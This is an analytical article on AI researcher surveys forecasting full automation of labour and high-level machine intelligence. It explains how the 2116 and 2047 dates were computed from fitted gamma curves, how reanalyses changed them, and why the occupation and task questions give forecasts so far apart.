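# AI researcher survey forecasts for the full automation of labour

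## What the surveys asked, whom they asked and what they found

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading artificial intelligence venues completed a survey about the future of their field. Of these, 774 gave usable answers about when machines will be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gives a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Another 1,714 answered about every *task* instead of every occupation, and their combined forecast gives a 50% chance by 2047.

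The questionnaire is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with various collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2018) reports the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports those from 2022 and 2023.

### The two definitions

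The occupation question counts an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines" can do the work to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour is the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that whichever occupation one picks, it would be possible to build machines "to carry out the task" and beat people on both quality and cost. Respondents were instructed to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a jury member.

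People can easily overlook that instruction when they quote the result. The question is about what machines could do, not whether firms buy them, regulators allow them or anybody loses a job. If machines could do all work but people still did most of it, full automation of labour in this sense would already have arrived. Cost does count, so a robot surgeon that outperformed human surgeons at ten times the price would not qualify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a reading that the instruction rules out.

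The task question is about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It has the same jury exemption and instruction about feasibility as the occupation question. Unlike respondents to the occupation question, respondents to the task question also had to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. The gap between the forecasts of 2047 and 2116 is odd because the two definitions otherwise describe nearly the same event, since it is hard to see how machines could do every task and still fail at some job.

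### Who received which questions

In 2016 Grace's team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 editions of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. In 2022 the team surveyed researchers from the same two conferences but contacted only a random half of them, because the other half of the email addresses were used for another survey. This time 738 people replied. For 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and wrote to everyone they could find who had published at any of the six venues in 2022. They had about 21,800 names and 20,066 email addresses, 1,607 of which did not work.

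Tripling the number of venues could have made the 2023 results hard to compare with earlier rounds. To check, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues split the 2023 respondents into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had not. The year in which the forecast reaches 50% (the "50% year" from here on) differed between the groups by a quarter of a year for high-level machine intelligence and by about six years for full automation of labour. The latter was the largest difference on any milestone, but it is small compared with the changes between rounds.

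No respondent received the whole questionnaire. Respondents were randomly assigned either the task question or the occupation question, with more people assigned to tasks. The two 50% years therefore come from different people in the same pool, but because assignment was random, differences between the two groups cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size.

Each respondent was also randomly assigned one of two answer formats for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents stated how many years it would take until the milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they stated the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For high-level machine intelligence, the last figure was 40 years because of an error in an early round, which the team kept for consistency.) Both formats give three points on a curve of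 probability over time, so in principle they should produce the same curve, but the fixed-years format produced later dates in all three published rounds. The headline figures pool both formats.

### The order of the occupation questions

Respondents answered questions about individual occupations before the question about full automation of labour, which covered all occupations. They first gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave a date for that too.

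Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues sorted the 2023 write-ins using the categories of O*NET, a US database of occupations. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39. A fair number of these researchers thought that work similar to their own would be automated last. Just before the headline question, everyone who answered the questions in the order written had named one of the jobs they thought hardest to automate and estimated when it would be automated. The people who got the task question did not do this exercise.

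### The dates in each round

The table gives the years in which the combined forecast reaches 10% and 50%. The 2016 answer counts include some answers that would have counted as invalid in the later rounds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| **High-level machine intelligence** | | | |
| Answers | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% year | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
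| 50% year | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| **Full automation of labour** | | | |
| Answers | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 10% year | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% year | 2138 (or 2136) | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2016 survey has two entries because the publications give different years. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put the 50% point 122 years after the survey, in 2138, and round the interval to 120 years in their abstract. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give 2136 for the same round in their main text and 2138 in their appendix. The 2136 figure probably comes from adding the rounded 120 years to 2016.

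The 50% year for full automation of labour moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the fourteen months or so to the 2023 round. The 10% year also moved later and then earlier, ending one year later than it began. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 round. The 2022 round closed in August, some months before the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 round opened in October 2023, so the obvious guess is that researchers had seen something that impressed them. The surveys cannot confirm that guess, and some of the movement in the full automation forecasts may be noise, since the 2016 and 2022 figures are based on only 97 and 202 answers.

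Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts using Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after removing the most extreme answers from each. This keeps a few answers like "ten thousand years" from deciding the result. The trimmed average for full automation of labour moved about 38 years earlier, with a confidence interval from 13 to 62 years and p = .0052. If researchers' views had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur roughly once in 200 such comparisons.

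So the shift towards earlier dates is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The test covers only the fixed-probabilities format, where each person directly names a year for the 50% chance, so it leaves out about half the respondents. It also compares individual answers, not the combined curves, so it doesn't give an error bar for the 48-year figure.

A fourth round took place in 2024. Its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, when Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. They had apparently not come out by early 2026 either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large survey of experts. The newest published answers therefore date from October 2023.

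### How far the respondents resemble the field

The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. These rates are ordinary for surveys of this kind. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. A similarly sized survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) had a response rate of 4%.

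A low response rate biases the results when the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tried to reduce this bias in two ways. First, in a 2023 pilot, the team offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Fifty dollars for a median of about 16 minutes should bring in some people who have no particular interest in the subject. Second, the invitation described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress". But the emails linked to earlier rounds and carried some of the organisers' names, so a curious recipient could have worked out more specifically what the survey was about.

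The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate. The women who replied expected less extreme outcomes from AI, good or bad, but this finding concerns AI's effects, not its timing, and women make up only about a tenth of the field. Citation counts and time in the field had no significant effect on the dates respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence. The 2016 respondents also leaned junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1 for non-respondents.

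Machine learning authors are only part of the AI field. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues point to a 2017 survey by Walsh, who put an almost identical question about high-level machine intelligence to roboticists and to AI experts more broadly. The median dates from both groups fell within eight years of the machine learning authors' median. This is reassuring for the question about tasks, but it is not evidence for the question about occupations.

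Where respondents studied is the characteristic that does correlate with their forecasts. In 2016, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia put the 50% point for full automation of labour 104 years away, compared with 131 years for those with a degree from Europe and 169 for those with one from North America. The question drew only 97 answers in total, so each group can only have been a few dozen people and the exact figures are not very reliable. But respondents who had studied in Asia also gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence than those who had studied in North America, at 30 years against 74. In 2023, the Asian-educated group still expected that milestone 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined.

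People from Asia replied to the 2023 survey at only 84% of the base rate. They made up about 39% of those who answered the task question and whose region is known. At equal response rates, the share would have been nearer 46%. Adding seven percentage points of people whose forecasts are 11 years earlier would bring the 50% year for high-level machine intelligence forward by roughly one year. For full automation of labour, even the 64-year gap between North America and Asia in the 2016 survey would shift the result by only about five years. This crude arithmetic suggests that uneven participation by region does not explain a date as late as 2116.

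### The reply to critics

Most public criticism of the survey has concerned its questions about catastrophe, where the median respondent put at least a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more willing to take part. Most of Grace's *FAQ* answers these critics, and on this point it answers them well. She finds that the median is still 5% among respondents who say they have thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She also works out a worst case in which the least worried 5% quit before the end and another 5% of the least worried skip the question. The median stays at 5%, because so many people near the middle gave exactly that answer.

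Neither calculation concerns dates. Grace does not repeat them for full automation of labour, and the results might differ there because the 50% year is a point on an averaged curve rather than the median respondent's answer.

Skipped questions cannot account for much of the 2023 result. That year, 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, which asked about the occupation of AI researcher in the fixed-probabilities format, had a 90% response rate. The 2022 round had a lower completion rate, with only 73% of respondents finishing, and it produced the 2164 forecast from which the 48-year drop is measured.

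Grace also lists limitations of the survey, the first being that experts' predictions are inconsistent and change with the framing of the question. She says these limitations don't undermine the finding about researchers' concern. That seems fair, because several differently worded questions about extinction all produced medians of 5% or 10%. The dates depended much more on wording. Members of the same pool were randomly given one of two wordings of nearly the same question, and the years by which the two forecasts reached a 50% chance were 69 years apart.

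## How the year 2116 is computed

The year 2116 is calculated from the answers of 774 people and need not be close to any date they gave. Each person gave three points on a curve of probability over time. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

### From three answers to one curve

Every complete answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. Respondents supplied the years in the fixed-probabilities format and the probabilities in the fixed-years format. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues discarded incomplete answers and those that gave a later year a lower probability, which is inconsistent because the event only has to happen once. They kept answers such as "never" and entered them as 100,000,000 years, whereas in 2022 they had entered the longest time that any other respondent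 gave.

The next step is to fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma curves start at zero, rise, and level off at 100%. Each one depends on two numbers: a shape k, which governs how slow the start is compared with what follows, and a scale θ, in years, which stretches the curve along the time axis. The probability that the milestone has arrived within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, taken from x = 0 to x = t/θ,

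where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve end at exactly 1. The computer looks for the k and θ that make the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve, (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))², as small as possible. This is the method of least squares. With two adjustable numbers and three points, the curve usually misses at least one of them.

The last step is to average the curves at each year. With N respondents, the combined forecast is A(t) = (F₁(t) + … + F_N(t))/N, and the 50% year is the year A(t) reaches 0.5. Grace and colleagues introduced this procedure for the 2016 round, and later rounds kept it.

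The 50% year is the date by which the respondents' average probability of full automation reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's own 50% year. Suppose three people put the chance of full automation by some date at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so this date is their combined 50% year, even though the middle person thinks full automation probably won't have happened by then.

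### What people actually answered

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis on AI Impacts' website, gives raw answers from the 2023 survey. The table shows those for full automation of labour. Its outer columns show the 15th and 85th percentiles, so 70% of the answers lie between them.

| | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
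| **Fixed-probabilities format** | | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| **Fixed-years format** | | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Only respondents in the fixed-probabilities format directly named a date for a 50% chance. Their median answer was 70 years, or 2093, rather than 2116. The 2016 round had a similar discrepancy. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives a median of 90 years for that question, while the combined forecast reaches 50% at 122 years.

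Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers, because someone who answers "never" contributes about 0% at every year and can lower the average by no more than their share of the sample. Averaging the dates would not have worked, because a few such answers can dominate the mean. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, roughly what three answers of "never" would produce among the 390 or so people in that format.

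### The effect of the answer format

The effect of the format is clearest in the task question, which is about high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the combined curve reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years in the fixed-years format. The raw medians also differ by a factor of two. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. In the fixed-years format, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

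AI Impacts' page *Chance date bias* reports that paid online workers showed this effect too, not only AI researchers. Nobody knows which format gives more reliable answers. The 2016 paper by Grace and colleagues cites earlier forecasting studies that found differences between the formats but gave no clear guidance about accuracy. The team therefore gives both formats equal weight, which is reasonable given the uncertainty, but it means that the published year depends on this 1:1 split. If everyone had received the fixed-probabilities format, the same researchers would very probably have produced an earlier headline date.

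The effect is harder to estimate for full automation of labour. The two sets of answers are fairly close where they overlap, with the median respondent putting the 10% point 40 years away in one format and 50 years away in the other. But the fixed-years questions stop at 50 years, when the median answer is only 10%, so these respondents' contribution to the combined forecast after 2073 comes entirely from the fitted curve.

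### A worked example

Two invented respondents illustrate this. Respondent P gives the median answers from the fixed-probabilities format, and respondent Y gives those from the fixed-years format. The real calculation has hundreds of curves, and the medians of three separate questions need not match any actual person's answers.

A gamma curve with shape 9 and scale 8 years fits P's answers reasonably well. It gives 7%, 51% and 88% at 40, 70 and 100 years, where P answered 10%, 50% and 90%.

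A curve with shape 2 and scale 94 years fits Y's answers very closely. With shape 2, the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/94)e^(−t/94). This gives 1 − 1.532 × 0.587, or 10.0%, at 50 years, 2.0% at 20 years and 0.5% at 10 years, where Y answered 10%, 2% and 0%. The curve reaches 50% only after about 158 years, in 2181, whereas Y's last answer was for 2073.

| Years from 2023 | P's curve | Y's curve | Average |
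|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| 70 | 51% | 17% | 34% |
| 87 | 76% | 24% | 50% |
| 100 | 88% | 29% | 58% |
| 158 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average crosses 50% between 87 and 88 years, which is 2110. This is close to the published 2116 partly by luck, but the example shows how a date like that can arise. The 2110 date is 18 years later than P's own 50% point because Y's curve is at 24% at year 87, a figure that Y never gave. The two curves are 8 percentage points apart at year 50, the last year Y was asked about, and 59 points apart at year 100.

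Small changes to the gamma curve fitted to Y's three answers hardly affect the result. A gamma curve with shape 2.2 and scale 78 years fits them about equally well and reaches 50% after 146 years instead of 158, but this moves the date when the average of P and Y reaches 50% by less than a year. A different kind of curve could matter more. For example, Y might expect the same fast rise as P, only ten years later. P's curve delayed by ten years gives 0%, 0% and 7% at Y's three dates. It fits Y's answers less well than the gamma curves do, but no worse than P's own curve fits P's answers. With this curve, the average would reach 50% in the late 2090s. Y's answers are not enough to tell which of these futures Y had in mind.

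Some answers contain even less information. At least 15% of people in the fixed-years format gave 0% for 50 years ahead, and so 0% for the earlier dates. Any curve that stays at 0% until 2073 fits those answers, whether it rises in 2090 or in 2900.

### Eventual certainty

All gamma curves end at 100%, so the method assumes that every respondent thinks full automation of labour will eventually become feasible. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance of it within 50 years and otherwise expects it never to happen. Their fitted curve still climbs to 100%, so the combined forecast includes confidence that they don't have. In the fixed-probabilities format, a respondent can at least write "never" in the 90% box, but the fixed-years format has no equivalent.

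For respondents who doubt that the milestone will ever arrive, the assumption makes the combined forecast earlier than their real view. The size of this error is unknown because the survey did not ask for the probability that the milestone never arrives. The error matters most in the upper part of the curve, where the forecast depends mainly on the respondents who remain unconvinced.

### What the reanalysis changed

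Adamczewski wrote new code for the 2023 data and first reran the original method. He got a 20% chance of full automation of labour by 2051, 50% by 2110 and 80% by 2843.

His 50% year is six years earlier than the published one, although the calculation should be the same. The combined curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, and much more slowly after that, so a difference of three points or less is enough to move the 50% year by six years. According to Grace and colleagues, small changes in code or data cleaning moved the 2022 forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2059 to 2060, even though that curve is much steeper.

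The average curve takes 733 years to rise from 50% to 80% because its upper part depends on so few people. Once most individual curves have reached the top, the average rises only as the remaining ones do, and these belong to people who answered "never", "500 years", or 0% for every date.

Adamczewski also plotted how the individual curves are distributed in particular years. In 2040 and 2060, a large majority are at very low probabilities and a minority are much higher. In 2080 and 2100, there are two big clusters, one near 0 and the other near 1. An average close to 50% around that time is therefore closer to a count of how many curves have already risen than to a shared view among researchers that the odds are about even. Some of this polarisation must come from the fitting, since gamma curves have to run from 0 to 1 and nobody in the fixed-years format gave a probability for 2080 or 2100.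 But in the fixed-probabilities answers alone, the even chance ranges from 20 to 200 years away, even with the most extreme 30% of respondents left out.

Adamczewski replaces the mean of the curves with their median, the value that half of them exceed at each year. The median forecast starts out lower than the mean and is higher by 2200, because a few respondents with unusually early or late forecasts affect it less. With opinion this divided, the choice has a large effect on the 20% and 80% points. But Adamczewski finds that his methods and the original ones give very similar results for the 50% year, so the late date for full automation is not due to taking a mean.

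Adamczewski doesn't claim that the median is right. One criticism of the mean is that it barely distinguishes between low probabilities. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%. A common alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 3.2% and 1.0% in these two cases. It fails on this survey because so many of the fitted curves are very close to 0 or 1, and a single one of them can determine the result. Adamczewski tried limiting the extreme values before taking the geometric mean. He found that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every probability above 90% to 90%. He thinks those limits are too severe for a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

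The gamma distribution fits some respondents' answers very badly. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve has 99.98% there, because least squares gives a gap of ten percentage points the same weight near the top of the curve as in the middle. Adamczewski tried a measure of error that penalises such misses more heavily, several other families of curves, and flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly, but none of them changed the combined forecast much. He says he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the gamma fits were acceptable to begin with. Any curve still has to extrapolate beyond the last answer.

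### One estimate for tasks and occupations

For his headline forecast, Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations because he considers them two wordings of one question. He resamples the occupation answers so that both questions have equal weight, uses the flexible curves, and takes the median. The result is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He prefers that people quote the 20% and 80% dates rather than 2073 alone, and he shows the spread of opinion around them. The middle half of the curves give probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

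AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends the report, and the organisation plans to use the new code for later rounds. Adamczewski has very high confidence that showing the range of responses is an improvement, high confidence in the flexible curves, moderate confidence in pooling tasks with occupations and very low confidence in using the median. The forecast dates depend mostly on the last two choices, because the flexible curves hardly affect them and showing the range doesn't affect them at all.

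One objection to pooling is that it hides the 69-year gap between the task and occupation forecasts, which most needs explaining. The 2073 figure also depends on weighting the task and occupation answers equally. If Adamczewski had counted every respondent once, the task answers would have made up more than two thirds of the pool and the date would have been earlier.

He anticipates this objection, writing that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable". He answers that Grace's team already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which also disagree, and that anyone who rejects pooling would have to report those separately too. This is a fair point about consistency, though it counts against the 2116 figure as much as it supports 2073. But both formats describe the same event in the same words. Respondents may have understood "every task" and "all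 occupations" as different events, and if so, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

Readers can also mistake fitted curves for respondents' actual answers. When *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported the pooled estimate, one commenter objected that at least a quarter of the experts were 100% certain of automation by 2103, and another replied that these experts must be overconfident. Some of them may be, but respondents were never asked for a probability in 2103. A respondent who gave a 90% chance within 30 years would have a fitted curve very close to 100% by 2103 without having claimed to be certain.

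## Why the question about occupations gives much later dates than the question about tasks

If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to name a job they couldn't do, since a job is either one complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones. So full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and should be at least as probable by any given year. It could well come earlier, because people do many tasks nobody pays them for. AI Impacts made the same point about the 2016 results, writing that high-level machine intelligence is "logically required to be after full automation of labor".

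In every published round, the year by which researchers forecast a 50% chance of full automation is later for occupations than for tasks. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

### Is a job just a bundle of tasks?

A surgeon's work includes cutting, stitching and reading scans, which are tasks on any definition. Deciding whether to operate, explaining the risks to a patient and directing the theatre team are less obviously tasks, but hospitals pay for them and people do them well or badly, so a broad reading of "task" includes them. Responsibility is harder to classify, because someone has to answer for a death on the operating table and the law may require that person to be human. But a legal requirement is a matter of adoption, which both questions exclude, and a patient's preference for a human surgeon falls under the same exemption as the jury member example.

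That leaves the vague parts of the job, such as noticing a problem that nobody asked about, or working out which of ten problems matters this morning. A machine might beat surgeons at every duty in the job description and still be a poor surgeon if the description omits these parts. The argument works only if "every task" includes them, and not just work that one person could hand to another as a separate assignment.

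The survey's wording supports the broad reading. Its definition of full automation of labour uses the phrase "to carry out the task" for what machines could be built to do, and "the task" there means a whole occupation. The organisers also meant the two questions to measure the same thing. AI Impacts (2022) labelled the occupation questions "HLMI via jobs" (HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence) in its survey software. But respondents had only the definitions to guide them, and these don't explain what counts as a task.

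In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues report a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that defined tasks more specifically, as the ones the O*NET database lists for existing jobs. But the definition also required machines to do only 90% of those tasks, and to beat only the median person paid to do them, so the survey's forecasts can't show whether the vagueness of "task" causes the gap. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warns that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with its own because of such rewording.

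### What random assignment can and cannot show

Because assignment was random, the gap is the result of an experiment, and something in the questions themselves must have made the answers differ.

In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski published, at least 85% of the task group gave a date within 50 years for a 50% chance of full automation, compared with at most half of the occupation group. Sampling noise aside, at least a third of these researchers would have given a different date if they had received the other question, which is too many for a few careless readers to explain the gap.

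The gap also appears in near-term forecasts, before any curve fitting. Among people who stated probabilities for fixed dates, the average chance of full automation within 10 years was 18% for tasks and 6% for occupations. Within 20 years, the averages were 35% and 12%.

The two questions differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the later dates. Readers can compare the questions directly in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of that year's questionnaire.

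| | Task question, 2016 | Occupation question, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | All occupations |
| Name of the milestone | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
| Forecasts requested just beforehand | None | Four named occupations, then one the respondent expected to be among the last |
| Assumption about science | Continues without major negative disruption | None stated |
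| Latest date in the fixed-years format | 40 years ahead | 50 years ahead |

In the published paper on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They add that if both questions refer to the same event, the difference would seem to be a framing effect, caused by how the question is put. That description is probably right, but it doesn't explain why mentioning occupations should make the dates later rather than earlier. As possible explanations, they mention the assumption about science, the preceding questions and the possibility that people see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the organisers did. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add two suggestions based on their experience of testing the questions. People may include physical work only when they think about occupations, or may think about adoption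 despite the instruction.

### Explanations that fit the answers poorly

One possible explanation is that only the task group had to assume that science would continue without disruption, so the occupation group could allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research. This would remove the logical contradiction, because a forecast that assumes no disruption can reasonably be earlier than one that doesn't.

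Suppose both groups had the same view of the technology and differed only in whether they were told to assume no major disruption. To bring the average ten-year probability down from 18% to 6%, disruption would have to prevent two thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise have succeeded by 2033. The median respondent gave extinction or something similar from AI only a 5% or 10% chance, so these researchers would have to think other kinds of disruption were surprisingly likely. Disruption may account for a few years of the gap, but I would be surprised if many respondents noticed that the assumption was missing.

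A more plausible explanation is that respondents were predicting when full automation would be adopted, not when it would become feasible. "Full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens to workers, and Grace and colleagues describe the 2016 question as one that "emphasized consequences for employment". In the fixed-years format, it asked how likely full automation was to "happen". On the other hand, the 2016 respondents saw the instruction to consider feasibility twice, the second time just before the final question. They also gave truck drivers an even chance of becoming automatable within ten years, which would be very soon if they were predicting when haulage firms would replace their drivers. And if adoption explained the whole gap, researchers would be predicting that employers will keep paying people for some 70 years after machines can do the work better and more cheaply.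 It would be strange for so many researchers to believe that, though some may.

Two results count against the idea that people read "every task" as every mental task and think of physical work, such as plumbing and surgery, only when a question mentions jobs. First, the jobs that respondents expected to be automated last were mostly not manual. Computing and mathematics came top in 2023, followed by the sciences. Second, the median forecasts in 2016 were an even chance of automating AI researchers after 50 years and of automating every task after 40. AI research needs very little manual dexterity, so these forecasts contradict each other even if "every task" means only mental ones.

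Researchers may have no settled opinion about the next century, but that alone would not explain the gap between the two forecasts. The forecast for occupations has changed much more between rounds than the forecast for tasks, as it might if opinions were unstable. But random variation should sometimes give occupations the earlier date, and this has not happened in three rounds. Uncertainty about 2116 also doesn't explain a threefold difference in the probabilities for 2033.

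A more psychological explanation is that people resist the thought of machines in charge. Automating all occupations includes automating chief executives, generals and ministers, which conflicts with the idea of AI as a tool that people control. Management was the fourth most common category among the jobs respondents expected to be automated last. But "every task" includes every decision those people make, so this explanation works only if the word "occupation" makes respondents think of leaders and the word "task" doesn't. There is no direct evidence for or against it.

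### Small tasks and the hardest job

The word "task" may make people think of something small and well specified. The survey uses it this way in questions about folding laundry or sorting lists of numbers. Someone with such examples in mind could expect machines to do every task decades before they can do the open-ended parts of a job.

A third forecasting method in the survey gives some support to this. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated those rates of progress and got a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far below the 93 for all occupations. The question concerned "the tasks studied in this area", which are usually narrow, so the result doesn't show that the earlier date is the better one.

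Seeing easy examples first can't explain the 77-year gap in 2016, because the question about every task came in the first of the survey's seven parts and the small tasks didn't appear until the fifth. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions for 2023, so easy examples might have contributed to the gap that year.

The examples given to the occupation group are a more promising explanation for the gap. AI Impacts concluded from the 2016 round that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. Respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to be automated fairly soon, so those examples should, if anything, have made the final answer earlier. But each respondent also picked a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and that would make the final answer later.

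The 2016 medians fit this closely:

| | One of the last occupations | All occupations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 200 | 200 | 100 |

People seem to have roughly repeated their answer about the hardest job when asked about all jobs. Some apparently gave an earlier date for all occupations than for the one they had just named, which is impossible because all occupations include that one. The median for all occupations was the lower of the two, which could not have happened if everybody had been consistent, unless different people skipped the two questions.

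Thinking about the hardest job is the correct way to answer, because full automation arrives only when the last occupation becomes automatable. The group asked about tasks should likewise have thought about the hardest task, but nobody prompted them to. On this account, the later date reflects more careful thought, and 2047 is earlier than researchers would say if they had considered the question more carefully.

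That conclusion may be wrong, because examples can distort answers as well as improve them. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. People who had seen example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Someone who has just chosen a job because it seems hard to automate may also forget how much machines that can do everything else would help automate it.

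Another part of the survey nearly combines the two milestones in one question. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimated how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and within 30 years. The median answers in 2023 were 10% and 60%. "Vastly better" is mostly a stricter condition than full automation of labour, though the 2016 wording allowed machines to be either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. It is hard for researchers who think such machines more likely than not within 30 years to also believe that the two milestones are 70 years apart.

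The narrow reading of "task" and the exercise of naming a hardest job therefore seem to be the best explanations, though adoption may also contribute. These factors could easily combine, and the published results aren't enough to separate their effects.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest test is to ask the same people both questions, in random order. If the gap disappears, most researchers consider the two milestones equivalent once they see them side by side, and the organisers could check which date moved. If the gap remains, researchers think a job involves more than its tasks, and the organisers could ask them what else it involves.

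A larger experiment could vary three parts of the question independently: whether it says "tasks" or "occupations", whether respondents first name the hardest example they can think of, and whether they must assume that science continues undisturbed. This makes eight versions. The two questions received 2,488 usable answers in the 2023 round, enough for about 311 per version. Each of the three comparisons would use all the answers, with 1,244 people on each side. If naming a hard example explains the gap, people who first name the hardest *task* should also give dates near 2116.

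Researchers can do some of this work without a new survey, because Grace and colleagues have released anonymised data and Adamczewski has released his code with the source data. Each respondent forecast four small tasks drawn at random from a list of 39. In any round where these came before the question about every task, an analyst could check whether people who drew harder tasks gave later dates for that question. The four named occupations don't allow this comparison because they were the same for everyone. The jobs that people wrote in vary, but respondents chose them, so a link between a difficult job and a late date might only reflect general pessimism about AI.

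The organisers also gave some respondents optional comment boxes to say how they had interpreted the questions. Even a few dozen remarks such as "I assumed this meant robots too" would help explain the gap. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the comments for this purpose, or any of the other tests.

### How people quote the two dates

The gap has no agreed explanation, and writers have mostly dealt with it by reporting only one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones, and of those, six gave only the task forecast and one gave both. Seven articles are far too few for a reliable percentage, and there are innocent reasons to prefer the task forecast, because it comes from more than twice as many answers and resembles the usual idea of artificial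 general intelligence. Still, readers of those six articles would not learn that a random part of the same pool of researchers, asked about occupations, gave a date 69 years later.

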